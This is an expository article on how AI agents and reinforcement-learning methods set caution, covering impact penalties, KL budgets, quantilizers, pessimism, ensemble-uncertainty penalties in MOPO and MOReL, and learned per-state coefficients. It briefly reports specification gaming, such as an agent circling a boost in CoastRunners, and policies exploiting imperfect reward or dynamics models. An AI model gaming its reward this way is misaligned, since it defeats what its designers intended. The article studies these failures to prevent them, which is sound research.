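# Caution that varies with uncertainty and stakes versus one global setting, in AI agents and in engineering

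## Why would one level of caution not suit every situation?

Conservatism, in the design of systems that make decisions, means deliberately limiting how far a system optimises an objective or a model that may be wrong, even though this reduces performance somewhat. An engineer does this by building a beam to carry more than the expected load, and an AI researcher by stopping a program from acting on every gain it predicts. Designers often set the strength of the restraint with one number, the conservatism coefficient, and apply it everywhere. It is written as κ below, though papers also use λ, β, α or μ. Other designers use adaptive conservatism, in which the restraint tightens in unfamiliar or dangerous cases and relaxes in ordinary ones.

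The need for restraint is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns from rewards which actions to take. Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action, a, in each situation, or *state*, s. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. But the reward is usually a *proxy reward*, a learned or written stand-in that can differ from what the designers want. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes an agent that got a high score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling over a single boost instead of finishing the race. The agent's model of the world can be wrong too. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset without trying actions in the environment, so it cannot check its predictions about actions that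 nobody took.

Even small errors in an agent's estimates can matter, because the agent picks the action with the highest estimate and so tends to favour actions whose value it has overestimated. Suppose that 100 actions are all worth zero and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average, all of it error. The overestimate grows as the agent searches more actions, reaching about 3.2 with 1,000.

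In language-model training, this effect is called overoptimisation, after *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). That paper used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained policies against an imperfect copy of it. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the distance and then fell, according to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

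### Four ways to set caution with one number

To limit an AI agent's side effects, researchers subtract an *impact penalty* from its objective. The penalty is a cost for changing the environment, or the options open in it, relative to a baseline. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) the agent maximises U = u − μR, where u is the task (such as curing cancer or filtering spam), R measures impact and μ is a scaling factor. The task term has an upper bound and the penalty has none, so no amount of success can justify unlimited impact. If μ is too high the agent does nothing, and if it is too low the agent may cause the impact that the penalty should prevent. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes a natural tuning procedure, which starts with a very high μ and lowers it until the agent completes the task. The resulting value fits that task but may not fit the next. Attainable utility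 preservation penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, criticise it for having no principled mechanism for choosing the penalty's weight. The experiments in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of game-like test environments, did not identify one best weight either.

A different restraint keeps the agent close to a reference policy, for example a language model before its reward training. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) over the actions that the new policy π takes, where π₀ is the reference. A designer either charges a KL penalty with a coefficient α or sets a budget K that the divergence may not exceed. How large should K be? Aouad and colleagues derived an answer for a stylised case in which the true rewards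 of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the proxy comes from M comparisons between pairs of responses. No policy within the budget can then improve on the reference by more than

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), a looser budget adds nothing that the data can support and only gives the optimiser more room to exploit the proxy. The growth is slow: a thousand times more comparisons justifies about 7 more units of divergence. In their tests a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences, and the square-root-of-log form fitted the results with an R² between 97 and 99 per cent.

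Their rule bases the budget on the total amount of data, so a prompt that resembles thousands of the training comparisons gets the same trade-off between proxy reward and divergence as a prompt that resembles none. Even a well-chosen coefficient may achieve little. In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty let policies reach a higher proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward.

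Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting an agent's search for the best action. Her *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human would be likely to take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. Since it takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, which is ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. At q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a full optimiser.

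Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately misleading rewards, and they beat the full optimiser on all three. Compared with plain imitation, q = 0.01 did substantially better on a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on a car-driving task and a pinball game. The method alone does not determine the right q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that setting q to allow more risk seems to improve performance until a failure that may come suddenly, so good results at one setting are poor evidence about the next.

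The last family is pessimism. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that holds many models of the world and updates the probability of each as evidence comes in. The agent considers the most probable models that together cover a fraction β of its belief, and follows the policy whose worst outcome among those models is best. An agent with β = 0.95 is "95% pessimistic". If the true environment is among its models, a high enough β makes it very likely that the agent never causes an unprecedented event of a given class. Such an agent avoids novelty, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand some decisions to a mentor. They also cite experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which extreme, worst-case pessimism did more harm than good.

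Restraint increases with μ, α and β and decreases with K and q. From here on, a larger κ always means more restraint.

### Shape and scale

Cohen and Hutter's β is one number, but its effect is not the same everywhere. Where the probable models agree, the worst case lies close to all the others and the agent acts almost as if it were certain. Where they disagree, the worst case is much lower and the agent holds back. Many adaptive schemes make this pattern explicit by scoring each action as

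estimated value − κ × u(s,a).

Here u(s,a) is the *uncertainty score*, an estimate of how unreliable the agent's prediction is for action a in state s. The score sets how large each action's deduction is relative to the others, and the coefficient κ scales all the deductions together. A fixed deduction is the special case in which u is the same for every action.

Only the product of the caution setting κ and the uncertainty score u affects the agent's behaviour. If a designer doubles every uncertainty score and halves κ, the agent behaves exactly as before. A value of κ can therefore be interpreted only alongside the estimator that produces u, and a value that proved safe with one estimator may be unsafe with another.

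The right level of caution can depend on three things. One is *novelty*, or how far the present case is from anything the agent has experienced. Cohen and Hutter want an agent to take a novel sequence of actions only when it is quite sure that its model still applies.

Another is *uncertainty*, which comes in two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the world itself, like the next roll of a fair die, and more data would not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. This kind of caution mostly concerns epistemic uncertainty, because that is where an estimate can be systematically wrong and a search can exploit the mistake. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) treats the two as relative to a model and its context, so a change of context can turn one into the other. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty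 Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), some epistemic uncertainty remains no matter how much data of the same sort is collected, and only data from a different source can reduce it. For example, if a thermometer always reads two degrees high, a million more readings from it would not remove the error, but one reading from another instrument would expose it. An estimator that lowers u as data accumulate would understate the uncertainty in such a case. In practice, a common uncertainty score is ensemble disagreement, the spread of predictions among several separately trained models.

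*Stakes* are how much would be lost if the estimate were wrong. They can be high even when novelty and uncertainty are both low, as in a routine heart operation. *Low impact agency* proposes combining stakes with uncertainty by forbidding high-impact actions whose value is low or highly uncertain. In its example, a model predicts that a person might commit a crime. The agent should not restrain him, because the benefit is debatable and the impact is large.

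### A worked example

Suppose an agent considers two actions separately and takes any action that scores above zero, the value of doing nothing. One action is familiar and actually good, with an estimated gain of 0.5 and an estimated error of 0.1. The other is novel and actually bad, with an estimated gain of 1.5 and an estimated error of 1.0.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if its estimated value, minus a deduction for caution, is above zero. A familiar action has an estimated value of 0.5 and an estimated error of 0.1, while a novel action has an estimated value of 1.5 and an estimated error of 1. No fixed deduction can allow the familiar action and stop the novel one, because it would have to be both below 0.5 and above 1.5. If the deduction is instead κ times the estimated error, any κ between 1.5 and 5 works, because 0.5 − 0.1κ is then above zero and 1.5 − κ is below zero.

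| Rule | Score of the familiar, good action | Score of the novel, bad action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deduction, c = 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 | Takes both |
| Fixed deduction, c = 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Takes only the bad one |
| Fixed deduction, c = 1.6 | −1.1 | −0.1 | Takes neither |
| Scaled deduction, κ = 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Takes both |
| Scaled deduction, κ = 3 | 0.2 | −1.5 | Takes only the good one |
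| Scaled deduction, κ = 6 | −0.1 | −4.5 | Takes neither |

A fixed deduction lowers every score by the same amount, so it can't change the order of the actions. When a bad action scores higher than a good one, a middle-sized deduction is the worst setting because it blocks the good action and lets the bad one through.

The *workable range* is the interval of κ that stops the bad actions and still allows the good ones. An action is allowed when its estimated gain divided by its estimated error exceeds κ. That ratio is 5 for the familiar action and 1.5 for the novel one, so the workable range here runs from 1.5 to 5. With many actions, a workable range exists when every good action has a higher ratio than every bad one. Adapting caution to uncertainty therefore helps to the extent that the ratio separates good actions from bad ones better than the estimated gain alone does.

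That depends on u. If the estimator gave the novel action an error of 0.2 instead of 1.0, its ratio would be 7.5, higher than the familiar action's, and no κ would block the novel action while allowing the familiar one. This happens once the novel action's estimated error falls to 0.3. Even with the original numbers, κ has to be above 1.5 because the estimator was too confident. It put the novel action's error at 1.0, but if an action with an estimated gain of 1.5 is truly bad, its true error is above 1.5. If u had always been at least as large as the true error, κ = 1 would have been enough to stop every bad action.

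Held-out data can supply such a correction. *Conformal prediction* is a calibration step that turns any uncertainty score into intervals with guaranteed average coverage. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it assumes nothing about the quality of the model or the form of the data distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a version that divides each held-out error by its u and takes a high percentile of these ratios, q̂. The interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus q̂ × u, so its lower end has the same form as the score above, with q̂ in place of κ.

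The user still has to choose the coverage. If the errors followed a bell curve with u as the standard deviation, 90 per cent coverage would give a q̂ of about 1.64, just inside the workable range of the example. At 80 per cent, q̂ would be about 1.28, and the agent would take the bad action. The guarantee also holds only on average, over cases like the held-out ones, and a novel action may differ from them.

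A scheme that lets caution vary can be judged by whether its u gives κ a workable range that a fixed deduction lacks, how wide that range is, and whether it stays the same across tasks. If the range were wide and stable, almost any sensible κ would do. If it narrows or shifts with the uncertainty estimator, the prior or the classification of stakes, the difficulty of choosing κ becomes the difficulty of getting that part right.

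## How does penalising ensemble disagreement work, and what is left to tune?

Some of the most direct tests of the rule "estimated value − κ × u(s,a)" come from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset. Each record holds a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. A *model-based* method uses these records to train a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state and the reward for any state and action. The method then trains the policy on the model's predictions as if they came from the real environment.

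The model is least reliable where the dataset has few records, and the policy tends to exploit its errors there. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies for simulated robots inside such a model without any safeguard. The policies did fairly well at first, but on several robots their real performance fell quickly after a few hundred updates.

### The penalised-reward algorithm

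*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) introduced model-based offline policy optimisation, which penalises the policy for uncertainty at every step.

1. Train several neural networks on the dataset, each from different random starting weights. Each network predicts the next state and reward as a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation. MOPO trains seven networks and keeps the five that predict 1,000 held-out records best.
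2. Pick a state from the dataset and let the current policy choose an action.
3. Pick one of the five networks at random and draw the next state and the reward r from its bell curve.
4. Compute u(s,a) from the ensemble and replace r with r − κ × u(s,a).
5. Continue from the new state for h steps in all, which make up one *rollout*, and store every step.
6. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, on a mixture of 5 per cent real records and 95 per cent model-generated ones. Return to step 2.

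A policy that passes through several uncertain states pays several times, while one that stays where the networks are reliable pays little.

MOPO's usual score is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. This is not strictly ensemble disagreement, because each network predicts its standard deviation on its own to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. But the robot simulators in these tests are deterministic, so the predicted noise mostly reflects what a network failed to fit. Yu and colleagues also tried a penalty based on disagreement.

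### Why the penalty gives a lower bound on the true return

The *return* of a policy is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. Let η(π) be the expected return of policy π in the real environment and η̂(π) its expected return in the learned model. We want to know how far apart these two values can be.

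Imagine a run that follows the model for the first j steps and the real environment after that. At j = 0 the run is entirely real, and as j grows without limit it takes place entirely in the model. Moving the switch one step later changes a single transition, and the effect on the return is the difference between the value of where the model sends the agent and the value of where the world would send it. Write g(s,a) for this difference:

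g(s,a) = (expected V(s′) under the model) − (expected V(s′) in the real environment),

where V(s′) is the return that the policy would go on to collect in the real environment from the next state s′. Now write S_π[f] for the expected discounted sum of any quantity f(s,a) along a run of π in the model, so that η̂(π) = S_π[r]. Adding up the effects of all the switches gives

η̂(π) − η(π) = γ S_π[g].

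This equation, which Yu and colleagues call the telescoping lemma, is exact. The whole gap between the two returns comes from model errors at the states that the policy visits in the model.

Nobody can compute g, because V depends on the real environment, but g has an upper limit. If every reward lies between −r_max and r_max, then |V| is at most r_max/(1 − γ). Let d(s,a) be the largest difference between the expected values of any function under the model and under the real environment, where the function's values lie between −1 and 1. This difference is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they do not overlap at all. Then |g(s,a)| is at most d(s,a) × r_max/(1 − γ).

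The crucial assumption is that the uncertainty score never understates the error, so that u(s,a) ≥ d(s,a) for every state and action. Yu and colleagues call such a score *admissible*. With an admissible score,

η(π) ≥ S_π[r − κu], where κ = γ r_max/(1 − γ).

(The paper uses λ for κ.) The right-hand side is the policy's penalised return in the model, which the algorithm maximises, so the policy's return in the real environment is at least that high.

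The main theorem follows in a few lines. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return. Then for every policy π,

η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2κ S_π[u].

The true return of π̂ is at least its penalised return, which is at least the penalised return of π, η̂(π) − κS_π[u]. Since η̂(π) can fall short of η(π) by at most κS_π[u], the true return of π̂ is at least η(π) − 2κS_π[u]. The theorem assumes a bounded and known reward, an admissible score and a training algorithm that finds the best policy for the penalised reward.

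If π is the policy that collected the data, the model should be fairly accurate on that policy's path, so S_π[u] should be small and π̂ should do about as well as π or better. The same holds for any other policy whose path the model predicts well, even if nobody followed that path while collecting the data.

### Why practice abandons the theoretical coefficient

In theory, then, κ needs no tuning. It converts model error into lost return, and the formula fixes its value. But the formula assumes that each error does as much damage as possible, and the resulting values are very large.

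If γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, then κ = 99. If the model also misplaces 0.5% of the probability at every step, then u = 0.01 everywhere and the deduction is 0.99 per step, almost the largest possible reward. Under the theorem, π̂ can then fall short of the best policy by up to 2 × 99 × 0.01 × 100 = 198. Returns range from −100 to 100, so the gap could never exceed 200, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing even though the model is accurate.

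In a deterministic simulator, d is even less helpful, because two slightly different point predictions do not overlap and d takes its maximum value of 2. Yu and colleagues offer an alternative that measures error as distance in the state space. If V changes by at most L for each unit of distance between states, then κ = γL. This is more sensible because it penalises small errors less than large ones, but they note that the assumption about L is generally impossible to verify. L also depends on the task. A centimetre of error may reduce return much more for a robot about to lose its balance than for one lying on the ground, so there is no reason to expect one κ to suit both.

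The other obstacle is that the score u, the largest predicted standard deviation, is not guaranteed to be admissible. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, so they let the user choose κ, advising a larger value if u understates the true error and a smaller one if it overstates it. κ therefore corrects for the estimator's inaccuracy as well as setting the exchange rate between reward and uncertainty. Since users generally do not know how inaccurate the estimator is, in practice they tune κ by trial and error.

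The trials used D4RL, a set of benchmark datasets for simulated robots. It includes three robots that learn to move (halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d) and four kinds of data for each, ranging from the steps of an untrained policy to a mixture that includes expert steps. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Yu and colleagues mostly tried κ and h at 1 and 5 and kept the best result. They ended with κ = 0.5 for one dataset, 1 for eight, 2 for one and 5 for two. κ therefore varies by a factor of ten across the datasets, though its values are not directly comparable with 99, since a standard deviation has different units from d.

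### A threshold instead of a graded penalty

Kidambi and colleagues, who developed MOReL at the same time, are also concerned about model error, but they divide state-action pairs into two groups. A pair is *known* if the model's prediction is guaranteed to be within a distance α of the truth, and *unknown* otherwise. When the policy takes an unknown action, the model moves it to an artificial halting state, where it stays and collects a large negative reward. (Their paper uses κ for the size of that reward; here κ keeps its earlier meaning.) In practice they train four networks and measure ensemble disagreement in the strict sense, as the largest distance between any two of the networks' mean predictions. They treat a pair as unknown if this distance exceeds a threshold that the user sets.

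Kidambi and colleagues also prove that the return in this modified model is approximately a lower bound on the true one. As the dataset grows, the errors within the known region shrink and one term remains, which is at most

2 r_max/(1 − γ) × E[γᵀ],

where T is the step at which the best policy would first take an unknown action. With γ = 0.99, γᵀ is 0.90 if that happens at step 10 and 0.007 if it happens at step 500. A gap in the data therefore costs a lot if the best policy soon meets it and very little if it meets it late. They show as well that no offline algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case, so some of the loss comes from the dataset and no setting of the caution parameter would recover it.

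In the earlier worked example, any threshold between the two estimated errors, 0.1 and 1.0, would have separated the familiar action from the novel one. But a threshold applies regardless of an action's estimated gain. A third action with an estimated gain of 10 and an error of 1.2 would score 6.4 under a graded penalty with κ = 3, and the agent would take it. A threshold of 1.0 would rule it out. Which is better depends on whether one trusts an estimate of 10 with an error of 1.2.

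Yu and colleagues argue for the graded penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states, whereas a threshold would end the rollout. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) found some support for this in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Model errors tended to come in spikes along a single rollout, and the predictions often became accurate again afterwards. They suggested penalising the bad steps without ending the rollout.

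The threshold is still in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that ends the episode in the unknown region with a reward of zero instead of a large negative one. This restrains a policy only where continuing would have earned a positive reward. If the usual reward were negative, the policy would benefit from entering the unknown region to end the episode.

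On D4RL, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6 in the comparison by Kidambi and colleagues. This is weak evidence for thresholds. According to Lu and colleagues, the MOReL figures come from a later version of the datasets with better data, and the released code differs from the published description, for example by having no halting state. They considered it unclear whether MOReL did better because of how it handles uncertainty or despite it.

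### How much a better score would help

If the uncertainty score is the weak point, a perfect score should improve the results. Yu and colleagues tested this by running MOPO with the true prediction error, read from the simulator, in place of u. They also ran it with ensemble disagreement and with no penalty. The test included two ordinary datasets and two tasks that require the agent to go beyond its data. In one, a halfcheetah has to jump, though the data come from a policy trained to run. In the other, a four-legged "ant" has to run at 30 degrees after data from running straight ahead. The table shows average returns, which are not on the 0 to 100 scale.

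| Penalty | Halfcheetah, mixed data | Walker2d, mixed data | Halfcheetah, jumping | Ant, running at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| True model error | 6,984 | not available | 3,819 | not available |

On the first dataset the penalty made no difference to the average, although results varied more between runs without it. On the tasks that required new behaviour it had a very large effect. Without a penalty, the jumping task averaged −981 with a standard deviation of 5,625, so some runs failed badly. Using either of the two imperfect scores as a penalty mattered much more than which one was used.

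Penalising the true error instead of MOPO's own score improved results by about 9 per cent on one task and made them slightly worse on the other. Yu and colleagues took the small gap as a sign that their estimator was good. It may also show that the size of the prediction error is not quite the right thing to penalise. In the derivation, what matters is g, the effect of an error on future return. If a model gets the angle of a foot wrong but the mistake doesn't affect how far the robot runs, penalising it makes the agent more cautious for no benefit. Even a penalty on the true error needs a coefficient to convert it into units of reward.

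There was also a limit to how far the penalty extended the agent's competence. When Yu and colleagues set the ant's task as running at 45 degrees, the return was 2,571, below the best run in the dataset (3,169). At 60 degrees it was 841, against a best run of 1,954, and at 90 degrees it was negative.

### Which scores follow the real error

Lu and colleagues compared six scores from the literature, all computed from the same kind of ensemble, on two simulated robots, halfcheetah and hopper. They measured the rank correlation between each score and the model's true error. A correlation of 1 means the score puts all steps in the right order, and 0 means it is uninformative. In the first test, they trained models on one dataset and tested them on others from the same robot. In the second, they trained policies in the model with no penalty, picked the ones whose returns the model overestimated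 most, and replayed those policies' steps in the simulator to find the true outcomes.

| Score | What it measures | Halfcheetah: other data / exploiting policies | Hopper: other data / exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | The noise that the least certain network expects | 0.78 / 0.58 | 0.71 / 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise difference (MOReL) | The distance between the two networks that differ most | 0.79 / 0.58 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
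| Ensemble standard deviation | Average predicted noise and spread of the means, combined | 0.82 / 0.61 | 0.79 / 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | The square of the ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 / 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Log-likelihood variance | How differently the networks rate the probability of one sampled next state | 0.13 / 0.04 | 0.36 / 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out KL | The KL divergence between one network and the rest combined | 0.03 / −0.02 | 0.11 / 0.22 |

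The first four scores perform similarly, with the ensemble standard deviation slightly ahead. On halfcheetah, all four did clearly worse on policies that exploited the model, the behaviour the penalty is meant to prevent. Those policies had trained without a penalty, so the test does not show how well a score works when a policy trains against it.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could pick out the spikes. Ensemble variance scored a step with one of the worst 1 per cent of errors higher than a step outside that group about 93 per cent of the time. But its average precision was 0.27, so on average about three quarters of the steps it flagged would be false alarms.

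The scores tracked model error more closely than they tracked distance from the data. The model accurately predicted some steps that were far from anything in the dataset and got others wrong even though they closely resembled the data. A penalty on u therefore lets the policy enter unfamiliar states if the networks agree on what happens there. This is an advantage over methods that penalise every departure from the data, provided that the prediction the networks agree on is accurate.

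### Why the best κ depends on the score

Changing κ can correct for a difference in scale between two scores, but Lu and colleagues also found differences in shape, which no κ can undo. The ensemble variance and standard deviation rank steps almost identically, but squaring makes large scores much larger relative to small ones. In their tuning runs, using the variance never produced high performance on hopper but brought significant gains on halfcheetah. So ranking the actions correctly does not settle how much caution each one should get.

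The score also depends on the size of the ensemble. MOPO and MOReL both take a maximum over the networks, which tends to grow as more networks are added, so a κ that suits seven networks may be too strict for fifteen. The ensemble standard deviation and variance were far more stable as the size changed. No ensemble size was best in every case.

To find out how well the method could do, Lu and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial based on earlier ones, to select the disagreement score, κ, the rollout length and the number of networks separately for each of the 12 datasets. Average performance was 65.2, compared with 34.2 for their own run of MOPO with its hand-tuned settings, and the improvement was statistically significant on 9 datasets.

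The hand-tuned settings could be far off. On the hopper dataset with expert data, plain imitation scored 111.9, the unpenalised method 56.0, and MOPO, with κ = 1 and rollouts of 5 steps, only 23.7. By the theorem, a policy trained on an admissible score should do about as well as the policy that generated the data, so either the score or κ was badly wrong. Lu and colleagues reached 105.8 with the same score, 12 networks, κ = 39 and rollouts of 43 steps. Longer rollouts let the policy practise further from the data, which carries more risk of error. A larger κ offsets that risk, so the two settings have to be tuned together.

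On the six datasets where the search chose the ensemble standard deviation as the uncertainty score, the best κ ranged from 0.99 to 37.28. Part of that spread may come from the other settings and from noise in the search, which used one run per trial. But such a wide spread would be unlikely if one range of κ worked on all six datasets, and the results suggest that the score adapts caution much better within a task than between tasks.

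### Where the scores stand now

The 2020 and 2021 results are out of date, but MOPO remains a standard point of comparison. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, compared published methods on a later version of the same 12 datasets. MOPO averaged 70.3, and the leading conservative model-based methods averaged between 80.0 and 83.6, with VIPO (2025) the highest. Because the datasets changed, the 70.3 does not mean that MOPO has doubled its old score. The comparison also does not show which uncertainty score is best, because the methods differ in their models and training as well.

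Ni and colleagues use the spread of the networks' mean predictions to limit rollout length, and subtract nothing from the reward. A rollout stops where the spread exceeds a chosen percentile of the values in the dataset. Their method, NEUBAY, averaged 80.1 with the cut-off at the largest value in the dataset, and adding a small penalty barely changed that. A percentile adjusts automatically to the scale of the spread, but the results were still sensitive to which percentile was chosen. The average fell to 69.6 with the cut-off at the 99.9th percentile and to 22.5 at the 90th. Using 5 networks instead of 100 gave an average of 65.9.

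| Left to set | MOPO (2020) | Best values found by Lu and colleagues | NEUBAY (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.5 to 5 | 0.21 to 39 | 0 |
| Ensemble size | 7, of which 5 generate rollouts | 6 to 13 | 100 |
| Rollout length | 1 or 5 steps | 5 to 47 steps | No fixed limit; often hundreds of steps |
| Score | Largest predicted standard deviation | Ensemble standard deviation (6 datasets), ensemble variance (3), largest predicted standard deviation (3) | Spread of mean predictions, used as a cut-off |

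### Tuning without the real environment

Yu and colleagues chose κ by the policy's final performance, and Ni and colleagues state that they tuned two settings per dataset in the true environment, as is common in the field. Someone who uses offline learning because trials are dangerous, such as in medicine, cannot tune this way. Benchmark scores therefore overstate the performance such a user could expect, and they don't account for the trials used to choose κ.

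To estimate how much performance is lost without tuning for each dataset, Lu and colleagues used one configuration for all 12 datasets, with 10 networks, the ensemble standard deviation and rollouts of 20 steps. An automatic rule adjusted κ during training to keep the average penalty κ × u near a target of 1. The average score was 49.0, which is 43 per cent higher than hand-tuned MOPO's and closes a little under half of its gap to the individually tuned version. Taking the better of two such configurations on each dataset raised the average to 57.8, but choosing between them again requires a test in the real environment.

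The target is easier to reuse across datasets than κ because it is in units of reward and does not depend on the scale of u. Someone still has to choose this single number, and it sets the average penalty to accept but not where to accept it. The rule usually settled on a value of κ within the first 50 rounds of training, and that value then applied to every state in the dataset.

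## Can the coefficient itself be learned for each state?

The automatic rule of Lu and colleagues found one κ for a whole dataset. Other methods make the coefficient a function of the state, κ(s). Most of these methods are *model-free*, meaning they learn no dynamics model. They train a network to estimate Q(s,a), the return an agent can expect after taking action a in state s.

Training repeatedly applies a *Bellman update*, which moves Q(s,a) towards r + γQ(s′,a′), where r is the recorded reward, s′ the recorded next state and a′ the action the policy would take there. In offline learning, a′ may be an action that nobody tried in s′, so its Q-value is a guess. If the guess is too high, the error spreads to Q(s,a) and then to earlier states.

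Two standard methods limit this with a fixed κ. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty that lowers the highest Q-values in each state and raises those of recorded actions. TD3+BC penalizes the policy instead of the Q-values. Its penalty is κ(π(s) − a)², where π(s) is the policy's action and a is the recorded one.

### Adjusting the coefficient with a trust region

Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, replaced κ in both methods with a small network that outputs a value κ(s) for each state (β(s) in their notation). They show that if the policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q), CQL's penalty equals −κ log π(a|s), averaged over the recorded actions. Both methods therefore pull the policy towards recorded actions, and the same rule can adjust the strength of the pull in either.

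Suppose that in each state the policy is a bell curve over actions, and let C_n(s) be its log-density n standard deviations from the mean. The coefficient network minimises the average, over the data, of

[log π(a|s) − C_n(s)] × κ(s).

If the recorded action lies within n standard deviations of the policy's mean, the bracket is positive and κ(s) falls. If it lies further away, the bracket is negative and κ(s) rises. The policy therefore gets more freedom in states where it already stays close to the data.

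A TD3+BC policy outputs a single action, so Luo and colleagues treat its usual exploration noise of 0.1 as the standard deviation. The bracket becomes (0.1n)² − (a − π(s))². If the policy's action is 0.2 away from the recorded one, the bracket at n = 1 is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, so κ(s) rises. At n = 3 it is 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05, so κ(s) falls.

The trust-region width n therefore sets how far the policy may stray before restraint tightens. It starts at 1, while the policy is still unreliable, and increases in equal steps towards a final value, stopping early if the bracket's average over the data becomes positive. The final value is 3 for most robot datasets, 1.5 for expert data and 5 for AntMaze, where a four-legged robot navigates a maze.

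Pulling a policy towards recorded actions also pulls it towards the bad actions among them, so Luo and colleagues apply the restraint only to selected data. Where the quality of the data varies little, they keep the runs whose return exceeds a threshold. For halfcheetah data from a mediocre policy, the threshold is 6,000 with CQL and 5,200 with TD3+BC. For the equivalent hopper data, it is 2,500 and 1,800. In datasets of mixed quality, the best runs cover too little of the state space, so Luo and colleagues pre-train two value networks and keep the records in which the action was better than expected for its state. For AntMaze, they keep the runs that reached the goal.

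The table shows average D4RL scores over four random seeds.

| Method | Coefficient | 12 robot datasets | 6 AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | Fixed | 83.4 | 22.0 |
| TD3+BC | Learned for each state, with selected data | 93.1 | 46.0 |
| CQL | Fixed | 85.9 | 49.0 |
| CQL | Learned for each state, with selected data | 94.9 | 67.8 |

The gains were largest on mediocre data, with TD3+BC rising from 58.7 to 101.6 on hopper. With expert data its score barely changed, as expected when imitation is already close to the best policy. The new versions also select data and apply layer normalisation, which curbs extreme Q-values, so not all of the improvement comes from κ(s). However, κ(s) does seem to contribute, because a fixed coefficient did worse than the adaptive one in a separate comparison.

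The method also still depends on a previously tuned coefficient, because the network's output can range only from 0 to 1.5 times the value used in the original CQL or TD3+BC.

### One multiplier for each state

κ(s) here works like a *Lagrange multiplier*, a coefficient that rises while a constraint is broken and falls while it holds. Constrained reinforcement learning uses multipliers to keep agents safe. The agent maximises reward subject to a limit d on its expected total cost, such as the number of unsafe steps. After each policy update, the algorithm changes κ (usually written λ) by a small step times (cost − d). The designer sets d, and the algorithm finds the κ that enforces it.

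A single multiplier controls only the average cost. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that it makes the policy too conservative in safe regions and unsafe in hazardous ones. The alternative is to limit the cost in every state and give each state its own multiplier. A continuous state space has infinitely many states, so *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) approximates the multipliers with a neural network. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does the same, with a separate learning rate for the multiplier.

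Networks that learn a multiplier κ(s) for each state are hard to train. The multiplier lags behind the policy, so it may overshoot by continuing to rise after the policy has become safe. Sharing one network across states makes this worse. Raising κ(s) at a hazard also raises it in nearby safe states, and later training can erase the penalty at a hazard the policy has stopped visiting.

Zhang and colleagues add a penalty of ½ρe(s)² for violations, where e(s) is the amount by which the expected discounted cost from state s exceeds the limit. The penalty takes effect immediately, which compensates for the multiplier's delay. They also calculate a target for each state, max{κ(s) + ρe(s), 0}, and train the network to match it by ordinary regression. Their convergence proof assumes that the return is concave and the cost convex in the policy, which is not generally true in reinforcement learning.

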